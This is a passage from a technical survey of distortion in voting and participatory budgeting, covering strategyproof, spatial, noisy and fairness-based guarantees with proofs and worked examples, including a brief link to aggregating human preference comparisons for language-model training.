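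Under strategyproof ranking rules, raising an alternative never lowers its chance of winning (non-perversity), and swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only those two alternatives' chances (localisation). Bhaskar and Ghosh's rules violate both properties, so they differ substantially from these ranking rules.

Their distortion is O(√(m log m)), though, which is no better than the harmonic rule's. The simple sphere above does much worse because it never picks any alternative with probability above 2/m. Even when every voter values only a, its distortion is m/2.

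### Almost strategyproof rules

Distortion can be much lower if the rule lets voters gain a little by lying. For any tolerance δ between 0 and 1, Bhaskar and Ghosh give a δ-truthful (approximately strategyproof) rule with distortion close to 1.

The exponential mechanism, a standard technique from research on data privacy, shows how this can work. Let S(x) be the total score of alternative x, and elect x with probability proportional to e^(εS(x)), where ε is a small number. One voter can change each total by at most 1, which changes each probability by at most a factor of e^(2ε). Lying therefore raises a voter's expected utility by at most that factor. The expected total score of the winner is within (ln m)/ε of the highest total, which is at least n/m. With honest unit-sum scores, the distortion is therefore at most

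1/(1 − (m ln m)/(εn)).

With ten alternatives, a million voters and ε = 0.005, no voter can gain more than about 1 per cent by misreporting, and the distortion is at most 1.005. With only a thousand voters, the same ε gives no guarantee.

The approval ballots described earlier, with a separate random threshold for each voter, also have distortion close to 1 in a large electorate, but Bhaskar and colleagues say this method is not strategyproof. Suppose a voter's threshold is 0.3 and their utilities for a and b are 0.6 and 0.4. An honest ballot approves both, but if the contest between a and b is close, the voter is better off approving only a.

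The same softening makes the threshold method approximately strategyproof. One ballot changes each alternative's approval count by at most 1, so electing x with probability proportional to e^(ε × approvals) limits the gain from lying, as before. The count only estimates welfare, which adds a further error. With ten alternatives, a million voters and ε = 0.005, the distortion is at most about 1.07, with probability at least 1 − 1/n over the random thresholds. Voters only have to judge which alternatives exceed a stated value, which is easier than scoring them all.

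The weakness of both rules is that voters can still gain slightly by lying. If every voter exaggerates to gain 1 per cent, the totals no longer measure welfare and the guarantee fails.

### Score voting in equilibrium

Bhaskar and Ghosh also ask what happens if the organiser elects the alternative with the highest total score and voters act strategically. They study the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare at an equilibrium, where no voter can gain by changing only their own ballot.

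When voters may misreport, the distortion of score voting at equilibrium is in general unbounded. If three or more voters all score a at 1 and everything else at 0, no single voter can stop a from winning, so these ballots form an equilibrium even if everyone values only b.

Equilibria like this are implausible, because they require everyone to start with a bad ballot. Bhaskar and Ghosh prove that the price of anarchy is close to 1 for equilibria that arise from natural dynamics, partly because one voter can rarely change the winner. Suppose all ballots are honest and one voter wants x to beat the leader, w. That voter already scores x above w, so exaggerating can raise x relative to w by less than 1 point. The voter succeeds only if the totals are less than 1 point apart, so electing x instead of w lowers the total honest score by less than 1 point.

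The result concerns voters who act alone. In the election with 100 voters, b leads by 43.9 points when everyone votes honestly, so no member of the majority can defeat b by changing only their own ballot. But if a party persuades all 51 majority voters to score b at 0, a wins, and no single voter can then gain by changing their ballot. The price of anarchy at that equilibrium is 1.86.

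## Do the comparisons hold under other assumptions about voters?

The guarantees so far mostly assume no restriction on voters' utilities beyond a common scale, and votes that follow those utilities exactly. Other models change one or both assumptions, and some reverse the order of the ballot formats.

### Costs as distances

In the spatial or "metric" model, voters and alternatives are points in a space, and the distance between a voter and an alternative measures how bad that alternative is for the voter. The points may stand for places in a town or positions on political issues. Voters rank nearer alternatives higher, and the rule uses the rankings without access to the distances. Distances must obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Distortion is now the total distance from the voters to the chosen alternative divided by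 the lowest such total for any alternative.

*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) uses an example with two voters to show that no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below 3. One voter prefers a, the other prefers b, and a and b are at distance 1. If a wins, the first voter may be halfway between the two and the second at b. The voters' distances then add up to 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so the distortion is 3. A coin flip gives an average total distance of 1, so its distortion is 2.

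Unlike the loss under unit-sum utilities, this factor does not grow with the number of alternatives. Suppose at least half of the n voters prefer w to x, and let D be the distance between w and x. Each of those voters is at least D/2 from x, since otherwise x would be nearer than w. The voters' total distance from x is therefore at least nD/4. Each of the remaining voters, at most n/2 of them, is at most D farther from w than from x. Together this adds at most nD/2, which is at most twice the total distance from x, so the total distance from w is at most three times the total distance from x.

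Indifferent supporters cause the worst losses under unit-sum utilities but do less harm here. They are at least D/2 from both alternatives, so they also add to the best alternative's total distance from voters.

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that even when no alternative wins every majority contest, some alternative has distortion at most 3. There is always an alternative w for which each voter i can be assigned a different partner j, so that i likes w at least as much as j's first choice, t. For any alternative x, the distance from i to w is then at most the distance from i to t, which is at most the distance from i to x plus twice the distance from j to x. Summing over all voters shows that the total distance to w is at most 3 times the total distance to x. Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a rule, Plurality Veto, that elects such an alternative. Each alternative starts with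 one point per first place, and the voters take turns removing a point from their least favourite among those that still have points. The last alternative with a point wins.

Lotteries achieve lower distortion. Electing a random voter's first choice has distortion 3 − 2/n, and the rule in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) has distortion at most 2.1248. No lottery based on rankings can guarantee less than 2.1126. Their rule generalises the stable lotteries behind the √m guarantee. A simple version uses a lottery such that, for any challenger, at most a third of voters on average prefer the challenger to both of two candidates drawn independently from it. Electing a single candidate drawn from this lottery gives distortion of at most 7/3.

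A lottery over many alternatives may be hard to explain to voters. In *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) prove that in every election some lottery over only two alternatives has distortion below 3, although the improvement they prove is tiny. No such lottery can guarantee distortion below 7/3, but one achieves 7/3 whenever half of the voters rank the same alternative first.

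### Approvals and intensity marks in the spatial model

Approval ballots lose their advantage over rankings if all voters approve their two favourites. The voters may all approve a and b while being located exactly at one of them, and the ballots don't show which. If the voting rule gives the other candidate any chance of winning, the expected distance from the voters to the winner is positive when 0 was possible, so the distortion is unbounded.

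Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, suppose instead that each voter approves every alternative within a certain radius. If all voters use the same radius, the distortion depends on the share p of voters who approve the best alternative. The bound is 3 if p is between 1/4 and 1/2, (1 − p)/p if p is smaller, and (2 − p)/(1 − p) if p is larger. It is 9 when 10 per cent of voters approve the best alternative and 6 when 80 per cent do. There is always a common radius that gives distortion of at most 11/3, but the organiser cannot identify it from rankings.

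Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, replace the radius with a poll of first choices. Each voter approves alternatives in order of preference until these include the first choices of at least a share k of the electorate. Suppose k is 1/2 and, among five voters, two rank a first and one each ranks b, c and d first. A voter who ranks d, b, a, e, c must approve d, b and a, which are the first choices of four voters in total. With k at about 0.382, the most approved alternative has distortion of at most 2 + √5 (about 4.24). No approval rule that relies on such polls and treats all voters alike can guarantee lower distortion.

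Intensity marks add little when voters rank many alternatives. In this model, a mark between two neighbours in a ranking means that the nearer one is at most α times as far away as the other. Optional marks leave the best distortion for a single winner at 3, since voters may not use them. For compulsory marks, *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* proves a lower bound of

1 + 2 × max(α, (1 − α^⌊m/2⌋)/(1 + α^⌊m/2⌋)),

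where ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down. With α = 1/2, this is 2 for two alternatives but already 2.88 for ten. The paper's own rule does much better than 3 when every voter has a strong preference near the top of the ranking. Ignoring marks can still be costly in a particular election. With ten alternatives and α = 1/2, a rule that ignores optional marks can have about 2.8 times the distortion of one that uses them.

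| Ballot | One winner | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First choice only | 2m − 1 | at most 3 |
| k favourites, unordered, k from 2 to m − 1 | unbounded | unbounded |
| First t places | between 2m/t − 1 and 6m/t + 1 | at most 3 |
| Approval guided by a poll | 4.24 | – |
| Full ranking | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| Exact distances | 1 | 1 |

Extra cardinal information helps less when preferences are based on distances, because rankings alone already give lower distortion. Replacing rankings with exact distances lowers the distortion for a single winner from 3 to 1. With unit-sum utilities and 100 alternatives, replacing rankings with exact utilities lowers it from more than 2,400 to 1.

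Even so, rankings may fall well short of maximum welfare, because a factor of 3 in cost can mean a small or a large loss of utility. If utility is 1 minus cost, tripling the average cost from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers average utility from 0.9 to 0.7, while tripling it from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers average utility from 0.7 to 0.1.

A rule chosen for the wrong model can also do badly. Gkatzelis and colleagues show that Plurality Veto's unit-sum distortion grows with the number of voters, and that the harmonic rule's spatial distortion is unbounded, because half of the time it picks an alternative at random, which may be arbitrarily far from the voters. With full rankings, a single rule can do well in both models. One of their rules removes alternatives with very few first places and then runs Plurality Veto. Its distortion is bounded by a constant in the spatial model and by order m² under unit-sum, the best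 growth rate in each. With short rankings, it is generally impossible to achieve the best growth rate in both. For example, a lottery that uses only first choices and has constant spatial distortion must have unit-sum distortion of at least order m√m, although a uniform lottery achieves m.

### Utilities built from features

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* assumes that each alternative has some amount of each of d features and each voter gives each feature a weight. A voter's utility for an alternative is the sum, over the features, of weight times amount. The weights and amounts are non-negative, and each voter's weights and each alternative's amounts add up to 1. For example, a voter with weights 0.8 and 0.2 has utility 0.5 for an alternative with amounts 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.8 for one with amounts 1 and 0. Each voter's list of weights must also be a weighted average of the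 alternatives' lists of amounts.

The best distortion for a lottery is then Θ(√d), provided the rule knows the alternatives' features. If it does not, a version of the Stable Lottery Rule still achieves order d. For a single winner, the best possible growth is between d² and d³. The paper's rule shortlists the alternative with the most of each feature and elects the shortlist's plurality winner:

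1. Each voter gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d. Since the voter's list is an average of the alternatives' lists, some shortlisted alternative has at least 1/d of that feature.
2. Each voter's favourite on the shortlist is therefore worth at least 1/d² to them.
3. The shortlist has at most d members, so the winner has at least n/d first places and welfare of at least n/d³. No alternative is worth more than n.

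With linear utilities, rules that pick a single winner still have much higher distortion than lotteries, as they do under unit-sum utilities. The main advantage of linear utilities is robustness to duplicates. Under unit-sum, a copy of an alternative raises m and takes part of each voter's single unit of utility, whereas with linear utilities it changes neither d nor the values the original alternatives can have. Ordinary plurality does not benefit, because its distortion is of order d times the smaller of m and n.

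These bounds apply to rankings. If the organiser knows the features, a voter who honestly reports d weights reveals their utility for every alternative, so a complete score ballot needs only d numbers.

The paper's main application is training language models on human preferences. People compare a model's responses, which developers commonly represent as lists of numbers. There are far too many possible responses for a bound that grows with m to be useful.

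### Noisy votes

In Alipour and Goyal's model, voters sometimes misorder alternatives. A voter ranks a above b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is a's utility minus b's and utilities lie between 0 and 1. A higher β makes errors less likely. With β = 5, a voter orders two alternatives correctly 62 per cent of the time if their utilities differ by 0.1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if they differ by 1.

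The mistakes reveal how strong preferences are. In a large electorate, a small difference in utility produces a nearly even split, while a large one produces a lopsided vote. Borda and Copeland use this information because they depend on how often each alternative beats each other one. For both, the distortion in large electorates is at most

β × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

whatever the number of alternatives. With β = 5, this is about 5.1. The bound becomes useless as the noise disappears, which fits with the unbounded distortion of both rules when votes are exact.

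Plurality can do much worse. Suppose 98 per cent of voters value each of 99 near-identical alternatives at 1 and w at 0, while the other 2 per cent value only w. With β = 5, each of the 99 gets about 1.0 per cent of first places and w gets 1.2 per cent. Plurality therefore elects w, which has a forty-ninth of the welfare of any other alternative. Full rankings can thus do much better than first choices at selecting a single winner. Under exact unit-sum votes, they can improve only the constant factor.

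The result depends on the noise having the same scale for every voter, since this makes the frequency of mistakes comparable between people. If some voters were more careless than others, a close vote could reflect carelessness rather than mild preferences.

Developers of language models often use the same noise model to learn from people's comparisons of responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied this problem and proved that Borda's distortion is at least about β and at most of order β². Alipour and Goyal lowered the upper bound to order β. This matters because some training methods combine comparisons much as Borda does. Gölz and colleagues also analysed maximal lotteries, in which no alternative beats a random draw from the lottery with more than half of the voters on average. These lotteries have a distortion of half the bound above, or about 2.5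 for β = 5. This is the lowest possible among lotteries that meet a criterion concerning alternatives that lose every head-to-head contest. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* assumes exact rankings and takes the worst case over all voters and alternatives, whereas this work averages over random comparisons.

### Public-spirited voters

Flanigan and colleagues assume public spirit instead of normalised utilities. In their model, each voter ranks alternatives by (1 − γ) times their own utility plus γ times the average utility of all voters, with γ between 0 and 1.

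Suppose a share s of voters rank a above x, and write A(a) and A(x) for the average utilities of the whole electorate. Each of these voters gives a a combined value of at least γ × A(x), because x's average counts for them even if they care nothing for x themselves. Their own utilities for a average at most A(a)/s. Averaging over these voters therefore gives

(1 − γ) × A(a)/s + γ × A(a) ≥ γ × A(x),

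so x is worth at most 1 + (1 − γ)/(γs) times as much as a. A plurality winner has s of at least 1/m, so its distortion is at most 1 + m(1 − γ)/γ. A Copeland winner beats or ties every rival either directly or through one intermediate alternative, so its distortion is at most (2/γ − 1)², which does not grow with m. For γ = 1/2, the two bounds are m + 1 and 9. For γ = 1/10, Copeland's bound is 361, so the guarantee is useful only if voters have a good deal of public spirit.

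The same argument can be applied to the ballots used in participatory budgeting.

**Rankings by value.** The organiser sorts projects into about log m classes by cost and picks one class at random. They then repeatedly elect a Copeland winner from that class until another project might exceed the budget. Each chosen project has at least a constant fraction of the value of any project left in its class, and costs within a class differ by at most a factor of 2. For fixed γ, the distortion is therefore of order log m, compared with at least √m for rankings under unit-sum.

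**Knapsack votes.** Suppose γ is 1/2 in the earlier election, where every project costs the whole budget and m equal groups name different projects. Suppose also that the group naming project z values only z, at 1, while each other group values only its own project, at 1/(m + 1). That value is just high enough for each of those groups to prefer its own project to z, although z's total value is m + 1 times that of any other project. A lottery that gives z probability 1/m has distortion of more than m/2, so the distortion under knapsack votes is at least of order m.

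**Threshold approvals.** Without a common scale, all utilities may be below the threshold. Every ballot is then blank, whatever the value of γ, and a rule can do no better than pick at random. A random threshold does not help, since the utilities may be smaller than any threshold the organiser is likely to draw.

Setting the threshold as a share of each voter's total utility prevents the blank ballots, but threshold approval can still do worse than rankings. Suppose all voters have the same utilities for ten projects: 0.6 for one, 0.1 for each of four others and 0 for the rest. With a threshold of 0.1, everyone approves the same five projects, so the city may fund one worth a sixth as much as the best. With rankings, every voter would put the best project first. Threshold approval's large advantage over rankings therefore depends on unit-sum utilities and selfish voters.

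### Alternatives that arrive one at a time

When alternatives arrive one at a time, as they do if a hiring committee interviews candidates in turn, voters cannot go back to one they have rejected.

For a single winner, *Distortion in Online Voting* proves that when candidates arrive one at a time, the best unit-sum distortion is about 2mn/3 if m is at least about log₂ n + 2, where n is the number of voters. In the bad case, the first two candidates each have half of the first places. Each new candidate then wins over half of the current choice's remaining first-place supporters and comes last for everyone else. Whether the committee keeps its choice or switches, the number of supporters halves each time, until only one is left. That voter may be indifferent among the candidates, while the candidate rejected at the start may have at least two-thirds of the maximum possible total value. With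 1,024 voters and 12 candidates, the distortion can exceed 8,000, compared with 73 for plurality if the committee can wait for all the candidates. The harmonic rule keeps its bound when candidates arrive one at a time, so lotteries have an even larger advantage over single winners.

The loss is much smaller for spatial preferences. Fujii, Oh and Sakaue prove in *Stay or Switch?* (2026) that the best distortion for a single winner rises from 3 to 2 + √5, again about 4.24, if voters rank all the candidates seen so far. Drawing one voter at the start and always following that voter's preference keeps the distortion at or below 3 on average if the order of arrival does not depend on earlier winners, and no lottery can guarantee less.

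Legislatures often vote only on whether to replace the existing law with a new proposal, so they never compare the proposal with laws they rejected earlier. With these ballots, majority voting can reach distortion 2T − 1 after T rounds, or 199 after 100 rounds. Requiring more than a majority to replace the existing law slows the growth of distortion to order √T, and Fujii and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can do better.

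## How fair can an outcome be when voters only rank?

A decision can maximise total welfare and still leave many voters with nothing. Suppose a city divides a budget between projects a and b, and 60 of its 100 voters value only a while the other 40 value only b. Giving all the money to a maximises total welfare but leaves 40 voters with nothing. In 2024 Ebadian and colleagues therefore also studied how fairly a rule can treat voters when it has only their rankings. The answer depends heavily on how fairness is measured.

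Fairness of this kind requires a lottery or a budget that the organiser can split. Without either, a single alternative wins, and a voter who ranks another one first may value nothing else, so the distortion is unbounded for all the fairness measures in the paper. A fairness guarantee applies to the outcome itself if the probabilities are shares of a budget, but only before the draw if they are chances of winning.

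### Four measures of fairness

Write u_i(x) for the utility that voter i expects from a lottery x.

Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off voter. In the city above, it is highest when each project gets half of the money.

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the voters' utilities, the nth root of the product of all n. It falls to 0 if any voter gets nothing, but it also rises when voters who are already well off gain more. In the city it is highest when a gets 60 per cent of the money. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) describes it as a compromise between total welfare, which ignores fairness, and egalitarian welfare, which ignores efficiency.

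The core is a concept from game theory, and Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, argue that it captures fairness in dividing public money. A group with 40 per cent of the voters may control 40 per cent of the budget. An outcome is in the core if no group could spend its share so that some members are better off and none worse off. An approximate version allows objections only from groups that would gain by more than a factor α. A lottery x is in the α-core if there is no group S and lottery y with

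(|S|/n) × u_i(y) ≥ α × u_i(x) for every voter i in S,

where the inequality is strict for at least one of them.

Proportional fairness comes from research on communication networks. It compares x with every other lottery y:

PF(x) = max over y of the average over voters of u_i(y)/u_i(x).

The lowest possible value is 1, because y may equal x. The value is infinite if some voter gets nothing from x but could get something from another lottery. Comparing x with single alternatives is enough, because the average is linear in y.

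If the organiser knows the utilities, the lottery with the highest Nash welfare also has proportional fairness 1 and is in the core, so it meets three of these standards at once. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) explains that if a 40 per cent minority of voters values only certain projects, the Nash rule gives those projects at least 40 per cent of the budget. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) notes that this lottery can be found efficiently by solving a convex program, an optimisation problem in which every local optimum is a global one. However, the Nash rule loses its fairness properties if project funding is capped.

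### Proportional fairness bounds the core and Nash welfare

A lottery x with proportional fairness α is in the α-core. Suppose a group S had an objection y. Dividing the inequality above by u_i(x) shows that u_i(y)/u_i(x) is at least αn/|S| for each member of S, and more than that for one of them. These ratios add up to more than αn over the group alone, so their average over all voters exceeds α, which contradicts the proportional fairness of x.

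The Nash distortion of the lottery is also at most α. For any y, the Nash welfare of y divided by that of x is the geometric mean of the ratios u_i(y)/u_i(x), and a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average.

A rule given only rankings must meet these standards for all utilities consistent with the ballots. Ebadian and colleagues say that an outcome is in the universal α-core if it is in the α-core for all such utilities. No rule can always find such an outcome with α = 1. In the three-voter election with rankings abc, bac and acb, suppose each voter approves only their first choice. The only division in the core then gives two-thirds of the budget to a and one-third to b. But if the second voter is indifferent between a and b, this division is not in the core, because all three voters can object together by proposing to spend everything on a.

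Another way to approximate the core is to require an objecting group to be larger than its proportional size, rather than to gain more utility. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026) applies this to committees and sets of projects. Some committee then always satisfies the core up to a factor of 6.24, however many candidates there are.

### Why these measures need no common scale

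Multiplying all of one voter's utilities by 100 leaves the ratio u_i(x)/u_i(y) unchanged. Proportional fairness and Nash distortion depend only on such ratios, so both are scale invariant. A rule's value on each measure is the same whether utilities are unit-sum, unit-range or unrestricted. For total welfare, by contrast, the best distortion rises from order √m to order m when voters have no common scale.

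Utility ratios still depend on where zero is set. Adding 10 to all of a voter's utilities brings every ratio for that voter closer to 1. The guarantee can therefore depend on whether unit-range also requires each voter's lowest utility to be 0. With two alternatives, the best lottery has proportional fairness 1 under this requirement, because a ranking then fully reveals a voter's utilities. Without it, the best possible guarantee is 1.5. An upper bound for unrestricted utilities holds under both definitions.

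### The worst case for a given lottery

Proportional fairness has a simple worst case. Fix an alternative a and a voter i, and let x(i, a) be the probability that the lottery x elects a or something voter i ranks above a. The voter values each of these alternatives at least as much as a, so u_i(x) is at least x(i, a) × u_i(a), and the ratio u_i(a)/u_i(x) is at most 1/x(i, a). The ratio equals 1/x(i, a) if the voter approves a and everything above it and values the rest at 0.

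Since each voter's ratio can be worst independently of the others, the proportional fairness of x in the worst case is

max over a of the average over voters of 1/x(i, a).

The worst-case utilities are approvals, with each voter approving a and every alternative ranked above it. One pass through the ballots is therefore enough to calculate a lottery's exact distortion. For total welfare under unit-sum, the worst cut-off on each ballot also depends on the lottery, which is why Ebadian and colleagues needed a search algorithm in 2026 to calculate the exact distortion.

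Take the three-voter election and the lottery that gives a probability 1/2 and b and c probability 1/4 each. For alternative b, the first voter ranks a and b on top, so x(1, b) is 3/4. The second ranks b first, so x(2, b) is 1/4, and the third ranks b last, so x(3, b) is 1. The average is

(4/3 + 4 + 1)/3 = 19/9, or about 2.11.

The averages for a and c are lower, at 16/9 and 10/9, so the lottery's proportional fairness is 19/9.

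### The fairest lottery for three voters

All three voters prefer a to c, so moving probability from c to a never lowers any x(i, a). The fairest lottery therefore gives c probability 0. Let p be the probability of a and 1 − p the probability of b.

- For alternative a, the first and third voters have ratio 1/p and the second has ratio 1. The average is (1 + 2/p)/3.
- For alternative b, the second voter has ratio 1/(1 − p) and the others have ratio 1. The average is (2 + 1/(1 − p))/3.

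Raising p lowers the average for a and raises the average for b, so the best p makes the two equal. This gives p² − 4p + 2 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2. The fairest lottery is (2 − √2, √2 − 1, 0), or about 0.586 for a and 0.414 for b. Its proportional fairness is 1 + √2/3, about 1.47.

| Probabilities of a, b and c | Proportional fairness | Unit-sum distortion |
|---|---|---|
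| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.111 | 1.913 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 (random dictatorship) | 1.667 | 1.667 |
| 10/17, 7/17, 0 (best for total welfare) | 1.476 | 1.545 |
| 2 − √2, √2 − 1, 0 (fairest) | 1.471 | 1.550 |

The fairest lottery and the one that is best for total welfare differ by about 0.2 percentage points, so pursuing either goal sacrifices little of the other in this election. Random dictatorship, which lets each voter assign a third of the probability, does worse on both. If the second voter cares only about b, it gives them a third of what they could have had.

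### A guarantee that grows like log m

Ebadian and colleagues prove that for any rankings some lottery has proportional fairness at most

2(1 + ln 2m).

The proof treats the choice of lottery as a game. The organiser picks a lottery x, and an opponent picks an alternative a and receives the average of 1/x(i, a) over voters i. The opponent may also randomise, with a lottery z over alternatives. The payoff is linear in z and convex in x, so mixing two lotteries x never gives a higher payoff than the same mixture of their payoffs. By the minimax theorem, as in the proof that stable lotteries exist, we can assume the opponent moves first, so it is enough to show that the organiser has a good reply to every z.

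1. The organiser replies to z by following z with probability 1/2 and otherwise picking an alternative uniformly at random. Each alternative then has at least half the probability it has under z, and at least 1/(2m).
2. Take any voter and go down their ranking, adding up the reply's probabilities. Let T_j be the total for the first j alternatives, so that T_m = 1.
3. The opponent picks the voter's jth choice with probability at most 2(T_j − T_(j−1)), and the ratio for that choice is 1/T_j. The voter's expected ratio is therefore at most twice the sum of 1 − T_(j−1)/T_j over all positions.
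4. For the first position this term is 1, because T_0 = 0. For the others it is at most ln T_j − ln T_(j−1), because 1 − t is never more than −ln t.
5. The logarithms cancel except for the first and last, so the sum is at most 1 + ln(1/T_1). Since T_1 is at least 1/(2m), this is at most 1 + ln 2m.

The logarithm appears because T can grow only from 1/(2m) to 1. An opponent does the most damage by picking alternatives at which T jumps by a large factor, but T can double only about log m times.

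The bound is 8.0 with ten alternatives and 12.6 with 100. A uniform lottery has weaker bounds of 10 and 100, since it can give a voter as little as 1/m of what they could have. The even mix in step 1 is convenient but not optimal. If the organiser follows z with probability 0.9, the same steps give a bound of (1 + ln 10m)/0.9, which is 6.2 for ten alternatives and 8.8 for 100.

Proportional fairness bounds the other two measures, so the same lottery is in the universal core up to a factor of order log m and has Nash distortion of order log m.

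Random dictatorship has no such guarantee, though it may look like the obvious fair rule. In the earlier election where m − 1 equal groups have different first choices and the same second choice, c, it gives c nothing and each first choice 1/(m − 1). If all voters like c as much as their first choice, everyone would get m − 1 times as much if the whole budget went to c. The result can't be much worse than this in any election. The ratio 1/x(i, a) is at most 1 divided by the share of voters with the same first choice as voter i, and averaging this bound over voters gives the number of different first choices, which is at most m.

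Rules designed for total welfare also fall short on fairness. Ebadian and colleagues prove a tight bound of order √m for the version of the Stable Lottery Rule that uses one fixed committee. If every voter ranks alternative *a* first and values nothing else, that rule selects *a* with probability only about 1/(2√m).

### Why no lottery does better than log m

The lower bound uses rankings that resemble a knockout tournament. In an example with eight voters and 15 alternatives, each voter has a different first choice, each second choice is shared by two voters, each third choice is shared by four, and all eight voters have the same fourth choice. Lower positions do not matter.

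Suppose every voter approves the same number of their top-ranked alternatives, but the organiser does not know that number. If the organiser knew it, the best plan would be to split the budget equally among the alternatives in the last approved position.

| Voters approve | Best division of the budget | Each voter gets |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1/8 to each first choice | 1/8 |
| Top 2 | 1/4 to each second choice | 1/4 |
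| Top 3 | 1/2 to each third choice | 1/2 |
| Top 4 | everything to the fourth choice | 1 |

For any lottery, let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the total probabilities of the first, second, third and fourth choices. The average voter's utility, as a share of the best possible, is p₁ if voters approve one alternative, p₁/2 + p₂ if they approve two, p₁/4 + p₂/2 + p₃ if they approve three, and p₁/8 + p₂/4 + p₃/2 + p₄ if they approve four. Across the four cases, the coefficients of each probability add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 15/8. Since the probabilities sum to at most 1, the four shares add up to at most 15/8, so at least one share is below 1/2.

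With k positions instead of four, there are 2^k − 1 alternatives, and some share is below 2/k. The best division gives all voters the same utility, and the lottery's Nash welfare is at most its average utility. The Nash distortion is therefore more than k/2, which is at least (1/2) log₂ m. The proportional fairness factor is at least as high.

The best lottery for this election gives probability 0.4 to the first choices and 0.2 to each of the other three positions. This makes the shares equal, so the lottery gets 40 per cent of the best possible in every case, a loss of a factor of 2.5. In general, the same calculation gives a factor of (k + 1)/2.

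The core has a weaker lower bound of (1/8) log₂ m. If the average voter gets less than 2/k of the best possible, at least half of the voters get less than 4/k of it. That half could divide its half of the budget in the best way, giving each member half of the best possible, a gain by a factor of more than k/8. The bound is trivial until m exceeds 256, but it shows that no constant α is enough for the universal core.

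In the limit of large m, the best guarantee for proportional fairness is known to within a factor of about 1.4. The upper bound grows like ln m if the organiser follows z with a probability that approaches 1 as m grows, and the lower bound, (1/2) log₂ m, is about 0.72 ln m.

### Computing the fairest lottery

The minimax proof shows only that the organiser could reply to any z, so it does not produce a lottery. To find one, Ebadian and colleagues minimise the worst-case formula directly. The function 1/t is convex, and averages and maxima of convex functions are convex, so the formula is convex in the lottery's probabilities. Repeatedly stepping downhill and then moving to the nearest valid lottery will therefore approach the optimum.

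The formula is difficult to optimise because it can become infinitely steep where a probability approaches 0. Ebadian and colleagues avoid this by excluding lotteries that cannot be optimal. Let β be the guarantee 2(1 + ln 2m), and suppose a share s of voters ranks a first. For these voters, x(i, a) is the probability of a, so the lottery's proportional fairness is at least s divided by that probability. If the probability is below s/β, this value exceeds β and the lottery cannot be the fairest. The steepness has a limit on the remaining lotteries, and the method comes within ε of the optimum in time polynomial in n, m and 1/ε. Standard optimisation software can also solve the problem.

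The excluded lotteries show that the fairest one gives each alternative at least 1/β of the share of voters who rank it first. With ten alternatives, a project that 40 per cent of voters rank first gets at least 5 per cent of the budget. This guarantee is far below the 40 per cent that random dictatorship would give it, because the fairest lottery keeps money for compromises.

### Two alternatives

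With two alternatives, Ebadian and colleagues also find the best lotteries for the fairness objectives. Let s again be the share of voters who prefer a. For proportional fairness, the best probability of a is

√s / (√s + √(1 − s)),

and the resulting value is 1 + √(s(1 − s)), which is highest, at 1.5, in an even split. For Nash welfare, the best probability p satisfies p^s = (1 − p)^(1 − s), and the worst distortion is √2.

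| Objective | Probability of a if 60% prefer it | If 90% prefer it | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, unit-range | 0.60 | 0.90 | 4/3 |
| Total welfare, unit-sum | 0.57 | 0.84 | 3/2 |
| Nash welfare | 0.57 | 0.82 | √2 |
| Proportional fairness | 0.55 | 0.75 | 3/2 |

Proportional fairness gives minorities the most. If 10 per cent of voters prefer b and value nothing else, a lottery that gives b probability 0.1 gives them a tenth of what they could have, so they alone add 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the average ratio. Raising b's probability to 0.25 reduces that to 0.4, while the 90 per cent who prefer a lose only a quarter of the value of their best outcome.

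### The worst-off voter

Rankings barely help with egalitarian welfare. Under unit-sum or approval utilities, a uniform lottery gives every voter at least 1/m, and no voter can have more than 1, so the distortion is at most m. Ebadian and colleagues show that no rule based on rankings improves on this by more than a constant factor.

In an election with m candidates, m − 1 equal groups of voters may each have a different first choice and all rank the remaining candidate, c, second. Any lottery gives some first choice, z, a probability of at most 1/(m − 1). The voters who rank z first may value only z, so their expected utility may be at most 1/(m − 1). All other voters may value c as much as their own first choice. Under approval utilities, splitting the probability equally between z and c would then give every voter 1/2, so the distortion, measured by the worst-off voter's utility, is at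 least (m − 1)/2. Under unit-sum utilities, those other voters value c at 1/2. Giving z probability 1/3 and c probability 2/3 would then give every voter 1/3, so the distortion is at least (m − 1)/3.

The utility class matters more with two alternatives. If some voters prefer a and others b, a coin flip gives every unit-sum voter exactly 1/2. No other lottery gives both groups more than 1/2, so the distortion is 1. Under approval utilities, the supporters of b may like a just as much. Electing a would then give everyone 1, so the coin flip has distortion 2.

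### The price of strategyproofness

Under unit-sum utilities, strategyproofness raises the distortion of total welfare only from order √m to order √(m log m), but it worsens proportional fairness much more. Ebadian and colleagues prove that every strategyproof rule based on rankings has proportional fairness of at least order √m, compared with log m for the best rule. The harmonic rule comes close to this lower bound, at order √(m log m).

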